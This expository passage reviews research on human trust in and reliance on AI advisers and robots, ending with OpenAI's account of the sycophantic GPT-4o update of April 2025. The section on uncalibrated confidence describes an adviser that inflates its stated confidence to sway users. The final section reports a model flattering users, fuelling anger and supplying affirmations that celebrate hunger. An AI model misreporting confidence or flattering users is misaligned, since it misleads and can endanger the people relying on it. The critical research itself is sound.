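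*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) applies a trust model to a car that repeatedly negotiates for right of way with a human driver. Unpredictable driving can help the car keep its influence over the driver, but it also makes the car seem erratic and lowers trust. The controller therefore estimates both the driver's current strategy, which can change quickly, and their overall impression of the car, which changes slowly. In a user study, people trusted this car more than ones that planned only for influence, and it avoided the loss in task performance that came with planning only for trust. The table-clearing arm also did better, in simulation, when it treated trust as one consideration among several.

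People also differ in how quickly they lose and regain trust. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise a group of simulated robots searching for survivors and to report whenever their trust rose or fell. Their model predicts trust at the next moment from current trust and recent performance, with separate coefficients for good and bad performance. About 59% of participants responded fairly evenly to both. Another 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the reverse.

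The researchers fitted the models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. A single model for everyone had a larger maximum error than the models for the three groups. Two of the group models also had a lower maximum error than models fitted to individuals, which the researchers attribute to people behaving differently from one session to the next. But the smallest group had only about four members, and the maximum error among four people will usually be lower than the maximum among 51. The researchers suggest assigning new users to a group instead of fitting a model to each, but they didn't test this on new users.

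Estimates of trust can also reflect how an experiment began. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a hidden-trust model to 16 people working with a delivery robot and estimated a 94% probability that a person started with low trust. The paper suggests the participants' age and the failures they had seen in practice trials as possible reasons. If a robot used this estimate in a workplace where nobody had seen it fail, it might underestimate people's initial trust and try to repair it unnecessarily.

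Some researchers have tried to infer trust from body movements, which a robot can observe even when its partner has no decision to make. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), 14 people held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt that they believed was a hazardous chemical. After each round, they chose between the robot's latest movement and their previous favourite, based on which better promoted trust. A program predicted these choices with 84% accuracy from measurements such as reaction time, head direction and how closely the person's hand matched the robot's speed.

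That figure is probably too optimistic for a new partner. The researchers had 210 real comparisons and added 630 artificial ones, labelled according to the nearest real examples. They then split the data without keeping each person's comparisons together, so the program could be trained and tested on the same people. The cues also differed from person to person. Paying more attention to the task was a sign that one participant preferred the new movement, while for another the sign was paying less. A robot therefore couldn't tell how to interpret these cues in someone it had just met.

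## An adviser that models how people use its confidence

Many AI systems leave the final decision to a person and give only a recommendation and a confidence level, such as "malignant, 90%". The robots that estimated their partner's trust changed what they did or recommended. Such an adviser can also keep its recommendation and change the confidence it states.

Designers usually try to calibrate an adviser's stated confidence, so that advice given with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, and they assume that people take the number at face value. Someone who is right 80% of the time on their own should then accept the advice when its stated confidence is above 80% and override it otherwise. But if people don't take the number at face value, a calibrated number can lead to worse decisions than a miscalibrated one.

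### Two readers of the same number

Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time and reads every confidence the AI reports as 15 points lower. When the AI truthfully reports 90% confidence, they read it as 75%, override the advice and are right 80% of the time. If the AI reports 97% instead, they read it as 82%, accept the advice and are right 90% of the time.

A second person is also right 80% of the time but takes the adviser's stated confidence literally. An adviser built for the first person might show 85% for advice that is right only 70% of the time. The first person would read this as 70% and sensibly override the advice. The second person would accept it and be right 70% of the time, 10 percentage points less often than when deciding alone.

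If half of the advice is right 90% of the time and half is right 70% of the time, the two people score as follows:

| Person | True confidence shown (90% and 70%) | Raised confidence shown (97% and 85%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reads numbers as 15 points lower | 80% | 85% |
| Takes numbers at face value | 85% | 80% |

An adviser that shows everyone the same numbers should therefore raise them only if more than half of its users are like the first person.

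### Learning how people respond to advice

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data on real people to decide how much to raise the AI's stated confidence. Participants answered two-option questions by placing a pointer on a scale with one option at each end. The surer they were of an answer, the closer they placed the pointer to it. They then saw the AI's advice as a marker on the same scale and could move their pointer. Confident answers earned more money when right and lost more when wrong.

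The four tasks had 32 questions each. Participants judged the period of a painting, the US city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level from census data. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for a trained model. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 points on average, so it was roughly calibrated.

| Task | Person before advice | Person after advice | Advice alone | Answers people changed |
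|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 35% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 48% |

The advice helped in every task, but people would have done better by always following it. They left about half of their answers unchanged, so the researchers built a human model with two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their answer, and another predicts by how much if they do. Both networks use the person's initial confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agree, and background information such as age, education and opinion of AI. With new participants, the first network scored a changed answer higher than an unchanged one more than 81% of the time.

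The adviser then displays:

displayed confidence = S(αA + β)

A is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence p, log(p / (1 − p)), and S turns log-odds back into a probability. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann-rational model. With α = 1 and β = 1, the display shows 73% when the original confidence is 50%, 86% when it is 70%, and 96% when it is 90%. Neither parameter can be negative, so the recommended answer never changes.

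A program chooses α and β to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

(1 − P(change)) × loss(first answer) + P(change) × loss(revised answer)

The loss is −log of the confidence that an answer places on the correct option. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person puts 60% on the wrong option and the AI recommends the right one. If the AI shows 70% confidence, the person has a 40% chance of changing their answer, to 50% on each option. If it shows 85%, they have a 60% chance of changing it, to 65% on the right option. Showing 85% instead of 70% lowers the expected loss from 0.83 to 0.63. If the person instead starts with 60% on the right option and the AI recommends the wrong one, showing 85% raises the expected loss from 0.58 to 0.83. This increase is slightly larger than the reduction in the first case, so showing 85% lowers the average loss only if the AI is right in more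 than about 55% of such disagreements.

The fitted display shows fairly high confidence even when the AI only slightly favours an answer, because the human model predicts that people will make little use of low-confidence advice.

### What the raised confidence achieved

The researchers tested both displays on new participants, 50 per task in the United States. Raising the confidence improved final accuracy in nearly every task, mostly for paintings and cities, where the advice was best. They then tested the same adjustment on 50 people per task in Britain, where it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = .009).

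The researchers had told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but it was more accurate than that for paintings and cities. The raised confidence may have partly corrected this understatement.

A further experiment with 100 people suggests that the details of the human model mattered little. One display showed the same high confidence for every painting, so it gave no information about how sure the AI was. After adjustment for people's initial answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this display, 28.5 with the fitted one and 19.0 with the original confidence. With only about 25 people per display, the first two results are indistinguishable. Most of the benefit seems to have come from presenting good advice with more confidence. People with the fitted display were 82.7% accurate in their final answers, well below the 90.1% accuracy of the advice alone.

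An obvious objection is that the adviser misreports its confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users. They reply that they aim to show why designers should model how people use advice, and that they are not proposing the method for practical use. They also compare raising the stated confidence to a nudge for people who don't fully understand what a confidence of 70% implies.

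But the reported confidence may affect more than whether someone accepts the advice. A doctor who sees 97% instead of 90% might skip a confirming test that a one-in-ten chance of error would justify. A second danger is that the human model may be wrong, as it was for the person who took 85% at face value. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that practical use would require an accurate model, perhaps one that allows for its own errors. Their adjustment uses the same α and β for everyone, and they tested it only where the advice was generally better than the people receiving it. If the advice were worse, pushing people towards it would make their decisions worse.

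### Whether people learn to correct the number

Vodrahalli and colleagues did not tell participants which answers were right, and their model of human behaviour assumes that the way people use advice stays the same. With feedback, people might learn what an AI's confidence numbers mean. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They then learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

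Each participant had one of four AIs, all of which were right half the time. The standard AI usually stated more than 50% when it was right and less when it was wrong. The overconfident and underconfident AIs shifted those numbers up or down, and the reversed AI stated high confidence when it was wrong. Participants' judgements of the AI improved with all four:

| AI | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
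|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of the participants who used it were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% for the other AIs.

Li and Steyvers describe what people believed with this formula:

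log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

The number b is the person's basic trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how wrong the person's belief was. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, though people varied widely. Someone with those average values would give the AI a 65% chance of being right when it said 50%, and an 89% chance when it said 90%. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI, so people gave it only a 13% chance of being right when it said 50%. That was still too high, because the AI was almost never right when it said 50%.

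Vodrahalli and colleagues' display also adjusts log-odds linearly, so a person could undo the adjustment exactly by learning b = −β/α and w = 1/α. The overconfident AI's log-odds were the standard AI's plus 1, which is the same adjustment with α = 1 and β = 1. With enough feedback, people might therefore learn to read a raised number correctly, but they could also learn to read an unadjusted one, which would make raising it unnecessary.

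Learning was unusually easy in this experiment. An ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, and feedback came immediately, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Participants also had no judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's. The people who underused the advice about paintings had already committed to an answer, and reluctance to change that answer may have caused more of the underuse than misreading the AI's stated confidence did.

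### Learning where an AI makes mistakes

People can also learn when to trust an AI by noticing which kinds of cases it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used the game in which Marvin labels objects as defective or not to study which patterns of error are easiest to learn. They describe one player whose Marvin was wrong about small circles. She lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She worked out only later that the colour made no difference.

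Teams earned more when a single rule described Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because players had more possible rules to consider. Random errors made learning harder still. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which may also have removed people who tried to learn the pattern and failed. Ordinary users may therefore do worse.

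A developer can instead tell people where the AI is weak. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether someone earned more than $80,000, most of them with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. Another saw an estimate of how often the AI was right about similar people, made by a second program trained on the AI's mistakes. Both kinds of information helped people tell when to trust the AI, and the second seemed to help slightly more. This approach is meant to improve people's use of advice without exaggeration, but it can still misinform them, since the second program was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the AI would be right.

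An update can make such knowledge obsolete, as it did for the doctor whose more accurate system began to make errors on elderly patients. In their paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85. If the new version gets all of the original 80 right, C is 1. If it gets only 68 of them right, C is 0.85, and users will see 12 errors on cases the old version got right.

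Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent this. When the researchers trained a model to predict hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved but its compatibility score was only 0.40. They then added a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. The penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance at first, but further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. In the game, a compatible update improved team scores. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, the new version might be wrong only about small blue ones.

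### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate

Accuracy also matters more in some cases than others, because people ignore advice when the AI seems unsure. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) models a person who can accept a recommendation or solve the problem alone. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. In the basic version, a person working alone always gets the right answer but loses 0.5 points for the effort, which leaves 0.5. Accepting advice that is right 75% of the time also earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average, so the person should accept only advice with a confidence of at least 75%.

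In an invented example, one AI has 95% confidence in its answers to 40 cases out of 100 and 70% confidence in the rest. If its confidence is calibrated, it gets 80 right. The person accepts the first 40 answers and solves the other 60 cases, so the team earns 40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.5 = 66. A second AI has 95% confidence in its answers to 60 cases and guesses on the other 40. It gets only 77 right, but the team earns 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.5 = 74. The second AI's guesses don't reduce the team's earnings because the person solves those 40 cases without using them.

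Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximize the team's expected payoff instead of the models' own accuracy. In predicting hospital deaths, a simple model's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 88.1% to 87.7%. But the payoff calculated from the actual outcomes fell from 0.800 to 0.765. This payoff fell on all four real-world datasets, with both kinds of model they tried.

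The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the training score and the actual payoff. This mismatch probably arises partly because the score depends on the probability the AI gives to the true answer. An AI that is right 90% of the time gets a higher score by claiming 99% than by claiming 90%, even if the person would accept the advice either way. Training can therefore reward overconfidence instead of better decisions. The argument about teammates still holds, but this method did not produce the benefit outside the artificial datasets. The researchers also assumed that users take confidence at face value, and did not test the method with real people.

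### Agreeing to build trust and disagreeing to help

The previous model assumes that people will accept good advice on hard cases regardless of what the AI says about easy ones. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) drop that assumption. In their human model, people keep their own answer whenever their confidence is above a threshold. When they are less confident, they accept the AI's advice with this probability:

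r = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees with them)

Amin and colleagues call r trust, although strictly it measures reliance. They cite evidence that people rely less on an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. Under this rule, an AI that is always right can have a lower r than one that copies the person. If people are right in 90% of the cases where they feel sure, the AI that is always right disagrees with them in the other 10%, so its r is 0.9, compared with 1 for the AI that copies them.

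Suppose a person is confident in half of all cases and is right in 90% of those. In the other half, the hard cases, they are right only 50% of the time. An AI that specializes in the hard cases is right in 80% of them, but it disagrees with the person in 40% of the confident cases. The person accepts its advice on hard cases 60% of the time, which makes them right in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of those cases and 79% overall. With a second AI, which agrees with the person in 95% of confident cases but is right in only 55% of the hard ones, the team is right in 72% of all cases. A system that agreed with the person as often as the second AI and advised as well on hard cases as the first would raise the team's accuracy to 84%.

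Amin and colleagues' system tries to do this by training two models. The aligned model learns to match people's answers where they are confident, and the complementary model learns to be right where they aren't. For each case x, the switching rule is:

show the aligned model's advice if Cₐ(x) ≥ C_c(x), and the complementary model's advice otherwise

Cₐ(x) and C_c(x) are the two models' confidence in their own answers. The system doesn't need an estimate of the person's confidence, because each model should be more confident on the kind of case it was trained for. If the aligned model is 95% confident about a picture of a petrol pump and the complementary model is 60% confident, the person sees the aligned model's answer. For an unusual dog, the figures might be 40% and 70%, and the person sees the complementary model's answer.

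The researchers tested the system on 4,054 images of five everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. The researchers used 4,644 judgements by real people to simulate human answers and confidence. On their own, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
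| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching by the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Switching by the models' confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching by the models' confidence gave the best team accuracy, 4.2 points above the best single model. But the switching AI alone was 7.5 points more accurate than the team, so its simulated partners would have done better to follow it every time. It was also far more accurate than any of the single models, which the researchers had stopped training early to leave room for people to contribute. Some of the team's gain may therefore come from a more accurate AI rather than greater trust.

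The simulated people also followed the rule that the system was designed around. Under that rule, agreeing with a confident person who is wrong does no harm, because they would have ignored the AI anyway. A real person might have rechecked their answer if the AI had disagreed, or become surer of a mistake when it agreed, but the experiment couldn't detect either effect.

### How the average team performs

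An AI often does better alone than the human-AI team it belongs to. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found that teams did worse on average than the better of their two members, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than the human alone, by 0.64.

The main exception was when people outperformed the AI, in which case the team beat both of them by 0.46. The team fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better at the task. Teams lost 0.27 on decisions and gained 0.19 on creating content, although the gain was not statistically significant. The content results are the most likely to have changed, since most of these experiments predate current chat assistants.

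The paintings experiment and the switching system both fit the less favourable pattern. In each, the AI's advice was better than the person's own judgement, and a better model of the person narrowed the performance gap between the team and the AI but did not close it.

A team can also fall short when both members rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know. (This is Saurabh Amin, not Hasan Amin, who worked on the switching system.) Suppose a test result raises a doctor's estimate that a patient is ill from 50% to 80%. An AI that has seen only the same result also says 80%. The doctor should stay at 80%, but if they count the AI's opinion as new evidence, their odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94%.

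In this theory, advice makes decisions worse when the harm from this double counting exceeds the value of what the AI adds. If the person and the AI share little evidence, even a weak AI helps. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI does harm and only a more capable one improves the person's decisions. If they share most of their evidence, the person does better without the advice however capable the AI becomes, and it is best to let one of them decide alone. Calibrating the AI's confidence doesn't prevent this, since its 80% was already correct.

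## What giving and receiving feedback does to a person's trust

Correcting an AI takes effort and draws attention to its mistakes, so a correction that improves the AI could also make the person less willing to use it. Designers who ask people for corrections usually think about what the AI will learn. The agents trained with praise and punishment used each button press as information about the task, and their models of the trainer did not account for how giving feedback might change the trainer's opinion of the agent.

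### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 of the 90 images, where they either missed a face or boxed something else.

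One group corrected every mistake by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed that the answers would go to the researchers at the end. For some people in each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds. For others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

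Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who made no corrections, whatever happened to its accuracy. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections, and less if it didn't. People who saw accuracy rise said so afterwards, so they had noticed the improvement. Making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (η² = 0.049), a gap of roughly 0.45 standard deviations between the two groups.

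Honeycutt and colleagues' main explanation is that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. Suppose someone sees 24 images that the system got right and 6 that it got wrong. If they remember every image equally, they will estimate the system's accuracy at 80%. If each mistake they had to fix counts as much as one and a half correct answers, their estimate will be 24 / (24 + 9), or about 73%. The researchers also suggest that people may have found the corrections a nuisance.

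Only the people who made corrections believed that the system was learning from them, so the two groups also differed in their beliefs. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) therefore varied correction and belief separately. In the first of its three new experiments, 107 people reviewed the same kind of images, and the system's accuracy was always 80%. Some people corrected boxes, while others only marked images as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told only some people that the system was learning.

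Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse (η² = 0.037), although it hadn't changed. But their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline. (The paper gives p = .050, while its test statistic implies about .057.)

These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract's claim that corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy even when the system improved comes from the 2020 experiment. The new experiment didn't vary accuracy, and it isn't an independent replication because it reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups. It could also have missed a real effect on trust, since an experiment of this size has only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a trust gap as large as the one in 2020.

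### Correcting something closer to an opinion

The other two experiments used a program that classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each decision. The researchers deliberately gave it some correctable flaws, such as treating "hardware" as a sign of history. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the program classified 80% of them correctly in every round.

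One group gave no feedback that they thought the program would use. A second group corrected its decisions and rated how relevant its five words were. A third group also chose and ranked five words of their own. There is a right answer to whether a passage is about history, but which five words best show this is partly a matter of opinion.

| Experiment | Task | People | Effect of feedback on perceived accuracy | Effect on trust |
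|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 2020 | Faces | 153 | Lower (η² = 0.035) | Lower (η² = 0.049) |
| 2026, first | Faces | 107 | Borderline | Not significant |
| 2026, second | Textbook passages | 144 | Not significant (p = .389) | Not significant (p = .431) |
| 2026, third | Textbook passages | 94 | Not significant (p = .422) | Not significant (p = .226) |

With the passages, the type of feedback made no detectable difference. People in all groups thought the program was becoming more accurate, whereas people reviewing faces had thought the system was getting worse. In the second experiment, everyone saw the passages in the same order, which might have made the program seem to improve. In the third, the order varied and the participants were computer science students, who perceived a smaller improvement.

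Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an obvious error feels like repairing a faulty product, while choosing words feels like teaching the program to think as you do. This would also explain why, in other studies, being able to adjust a system to their preferences made people more satisfied with it or more willing to use it. The highlighted words may also have helped people understand the program and gradually accept its reasoning.

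The experiments can't separate these explanations. The tasks differed in much more than how subjective they were, and only the text program explained its decisions. The second experiment had about 48 people per group and the third had 31, so both could have missed an effect as large as the one in 2020. People also had to review every item in all four experiments, whereas many real systems make feedback optional, so users can ignore errors they don't want to fix.

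### Showing people whether the AI was right

A person can also receive feedback by learning after each decision whether the AI was right. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024, first released in 2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues tested this outcome feedback in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some saw the real outcome after each revision, and some saw an explanation of the AI's estimate.

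The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI with a number called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Suppose a person's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 80%:

| Final estimate | Weight on advice | Meaning |
|---:|---:|---|
| 30% | −0.25 | Moved away from the AI (contradicting) |
| 40% | 0 | Ignored the AI |
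| 60% | 0.5 | Went halfway |
| 80% | 1 | Adopted the AI's estimate |
| 90% | 1.25 | Went past the AI (overshooting) |

Ahn and colleagues call this behavioural trust, though it strictly measures reliance. They excluded cases where the two estimates differed by less than 15 percentage points, because the slider moved in steps of 5 points and couldn't register small adjustments properly.

Outcome feedback raised the weight people gave to advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Explanations had no reliable effect. People's errors fell by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the reduction was not statistically significant.

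Ahn and colleagues looked at unusual responses to find out why performance improved less than reliance. Overshooting rose from 8.5% of cases without outcome feedback to 21.3% with it, and contradicting rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. They call overshooting "overtrust" and contradicting "undertrust." Other researchers usually use "overtrust" to mean accepting wrong advice, but a person can overshoot advice that is right.

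Contradicting the AI clearly made predictions worse on average. Overshooting is less clearly a mistake, since the largest improvement in the researchers' regression is at a weight of about 2. The way they measured error helps explain this: they used the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, which counts as 100% if the couple matched and 0% if they didn't. If the AI correctly gives a couple an 80% chance, a person who answers 80% will be off by 32 points on average (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80), while a person who answers 100% will be off by only 20. But participants' pay depended on the squared error, which is lower on average for the person who answers 80% (0.16 against 0.20). Overshooting could therefore improve measured performance while costing the participant money.

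Outcome feedback also made people react strongly to single failures. When following the AI had made a prediction worse, people gave its next estimate less weight, and their next error tended to be larger. People who saw no outcomes showed no such drop in reliance. The AI was better than participants on average, so relying on it less after one bad result was usually a mistake. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the broader pattern of people learning that the AI was good and then overreacting to some of its errors.

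### Whether outcome feedback helps the team

Most experiments on human-AI teams have withheld outcomes from participants. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten had any conditions with outcome feedback. They compared synergy with and without it. The estimates below are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals. A positive number means that the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

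| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| AI explained its advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The overall difference would be large enough to matter if it were real, but the evidence for it is weak. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely under models in which feedback makes a difference as under models in which it doesn't. The evidence is much stronger for studies with explanations, where the ratio was 21, but only 24 of the 172 results in that comparison involved outcome feedback.

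None of the 74 studies varied outcome feedback experimentally. The ones that provided it may have had tasks that were easier to learn or AIs that were more suitable, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it directly. When they added the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered to the model one at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same.

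Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help once people can check them against outcomes. Ahn and colleagues varied whether participants saw explanations and outcomes, and found no sign that the two worked better together, for either reliance or accuracy. Their experiments are better evidence about cause, but they used only one task and one style of explanation, a bar chart of the factors behind the AI's estimate. Participants also saw only ten outcomes that counted, which may be too few to learn which kinds of explanation go with wrong answers.

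### Beliefs that stay the same

Outcome feedback can help only if people take it in. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each did ten rounds of three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning travel and answering questions about images. In every round, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it and found out whether it was right. They then stated, from 0 to 100%, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

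After 67.3% of the rounds, the stated belief didn't change at all. The researchers compared the changes with a Bayesian benchmark:

new belief = (n × p + c) / (n + c + f)

Here p is the person's belief at the start of the task, and c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers since then. The starting belief counts as much as n answers. With p = 70% and n = 10, one right answer raises the belief to 8/11, or 73%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 7/11, or 64%.

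On average, stated beliefs responded about half as strongly as the benchmark (a slope of 0.49), but among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.95. The average can therefore be misleading about individuals. If the benchmark falls by 6 points, an average drop of 3 could mean that everyone lowered their belief by 3, or that half lowered it by 6 and the rest didn't change it. Leaving out unchanged reports is bound to make the response look stronger, so the second slope doesn't show that people are nearly perfect learners.

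A person's belief can change without their report changing. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10% would still report 70% after the right answer above, but would report 60% after the wrong one. Rounding doesn't easily explain why some people's reports never changed in 30 rounds. At the end of a task, their stated beliefs were still about 30 percentage points from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else, and the AI had surprised both groups about equally. They may have stopped learning, or they may not have bothered to move the slider.

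These stated beliefs do seem to be related to behaviour. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the same researchers' original analysis of the data, people who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it decide.

### Allowing for these effects in a human model

The face experiments and the speed-dating experiments seem to give conflicting results on how seeing an AI's errors affects people. One likely reason is the participants' skill at each task. Anyone can spot a face, so reviewing the images could only show participants where the system was worse than they were. The speed-dating AI was better than most participants, and the outcomes gave them evidence of this. A model of a person should therefore include their own ability, or at least their confidence in it, as well as the AI's record.

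It would also need a rule for how beliefs change. One of the rules that Biswas and colleagues tested uses different step sizes for good and bad news:

new belief = old belief + α × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. If a person's belief is 80%, and α is 0.1 for successes and 0.2 for failures, a success raises the belief to 82% and a failure lowers it to 64%. This good-and-bad-news rule best described 26% of the sequences the researchers could classify, and "no change" best described 36%. Ten rounds are too few to be sure which rule a person follows. When the researchers simulated people who followed the good-and-bad-news rule, their method identified it only 40% of the time.

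A designer could extend this rule by making the step after a failure larger when the person has to correct the error, and by giving each person a probability of not updating. Predicting reliance would require another rule, because the speed-dating participants sometimes went past the AI's advice or moved away from it, and a model that allows only accepting and overriding would miss both responses.

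An AI with such a model could weigh what it would learn from a correction against how much asking for it would reduce the user's trust. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, its user is right 65% of the time alone, and the user accepts 90% of its advice regardless of whether it is right. The team is then right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 65% = 78.5% of the time. If corrections raise the AI's accuracy to 85% but lower acceptance to 70%, the team is right 79% of the time, which is barely better. If acceptance falls below 67.5%, the team does worse than before, even though the AI has improved.

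The face experiments don't provide those numbers, because Honeycutt and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the system but never had them decide whether to rely on it.

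## A chat assistant tuned on its users' approval

A chat user can rate a reply with one click, which takes less effort than redrawing a box around a face. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards when it trained an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update came out in April 2025 and flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

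OpenAI briefly explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage, late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

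OpenAI itself said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it provided them.

OpenAI's update combined several adjustments, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the first account, OpenAI regularly uses such ratings to train its models, so the new element in April was apparently the separate signal.

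The company is much less certain about which change caused the harm. Its "early assessment" was that each may have contributed. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data "likely" made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI sounded more definite in its first account, where it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away.

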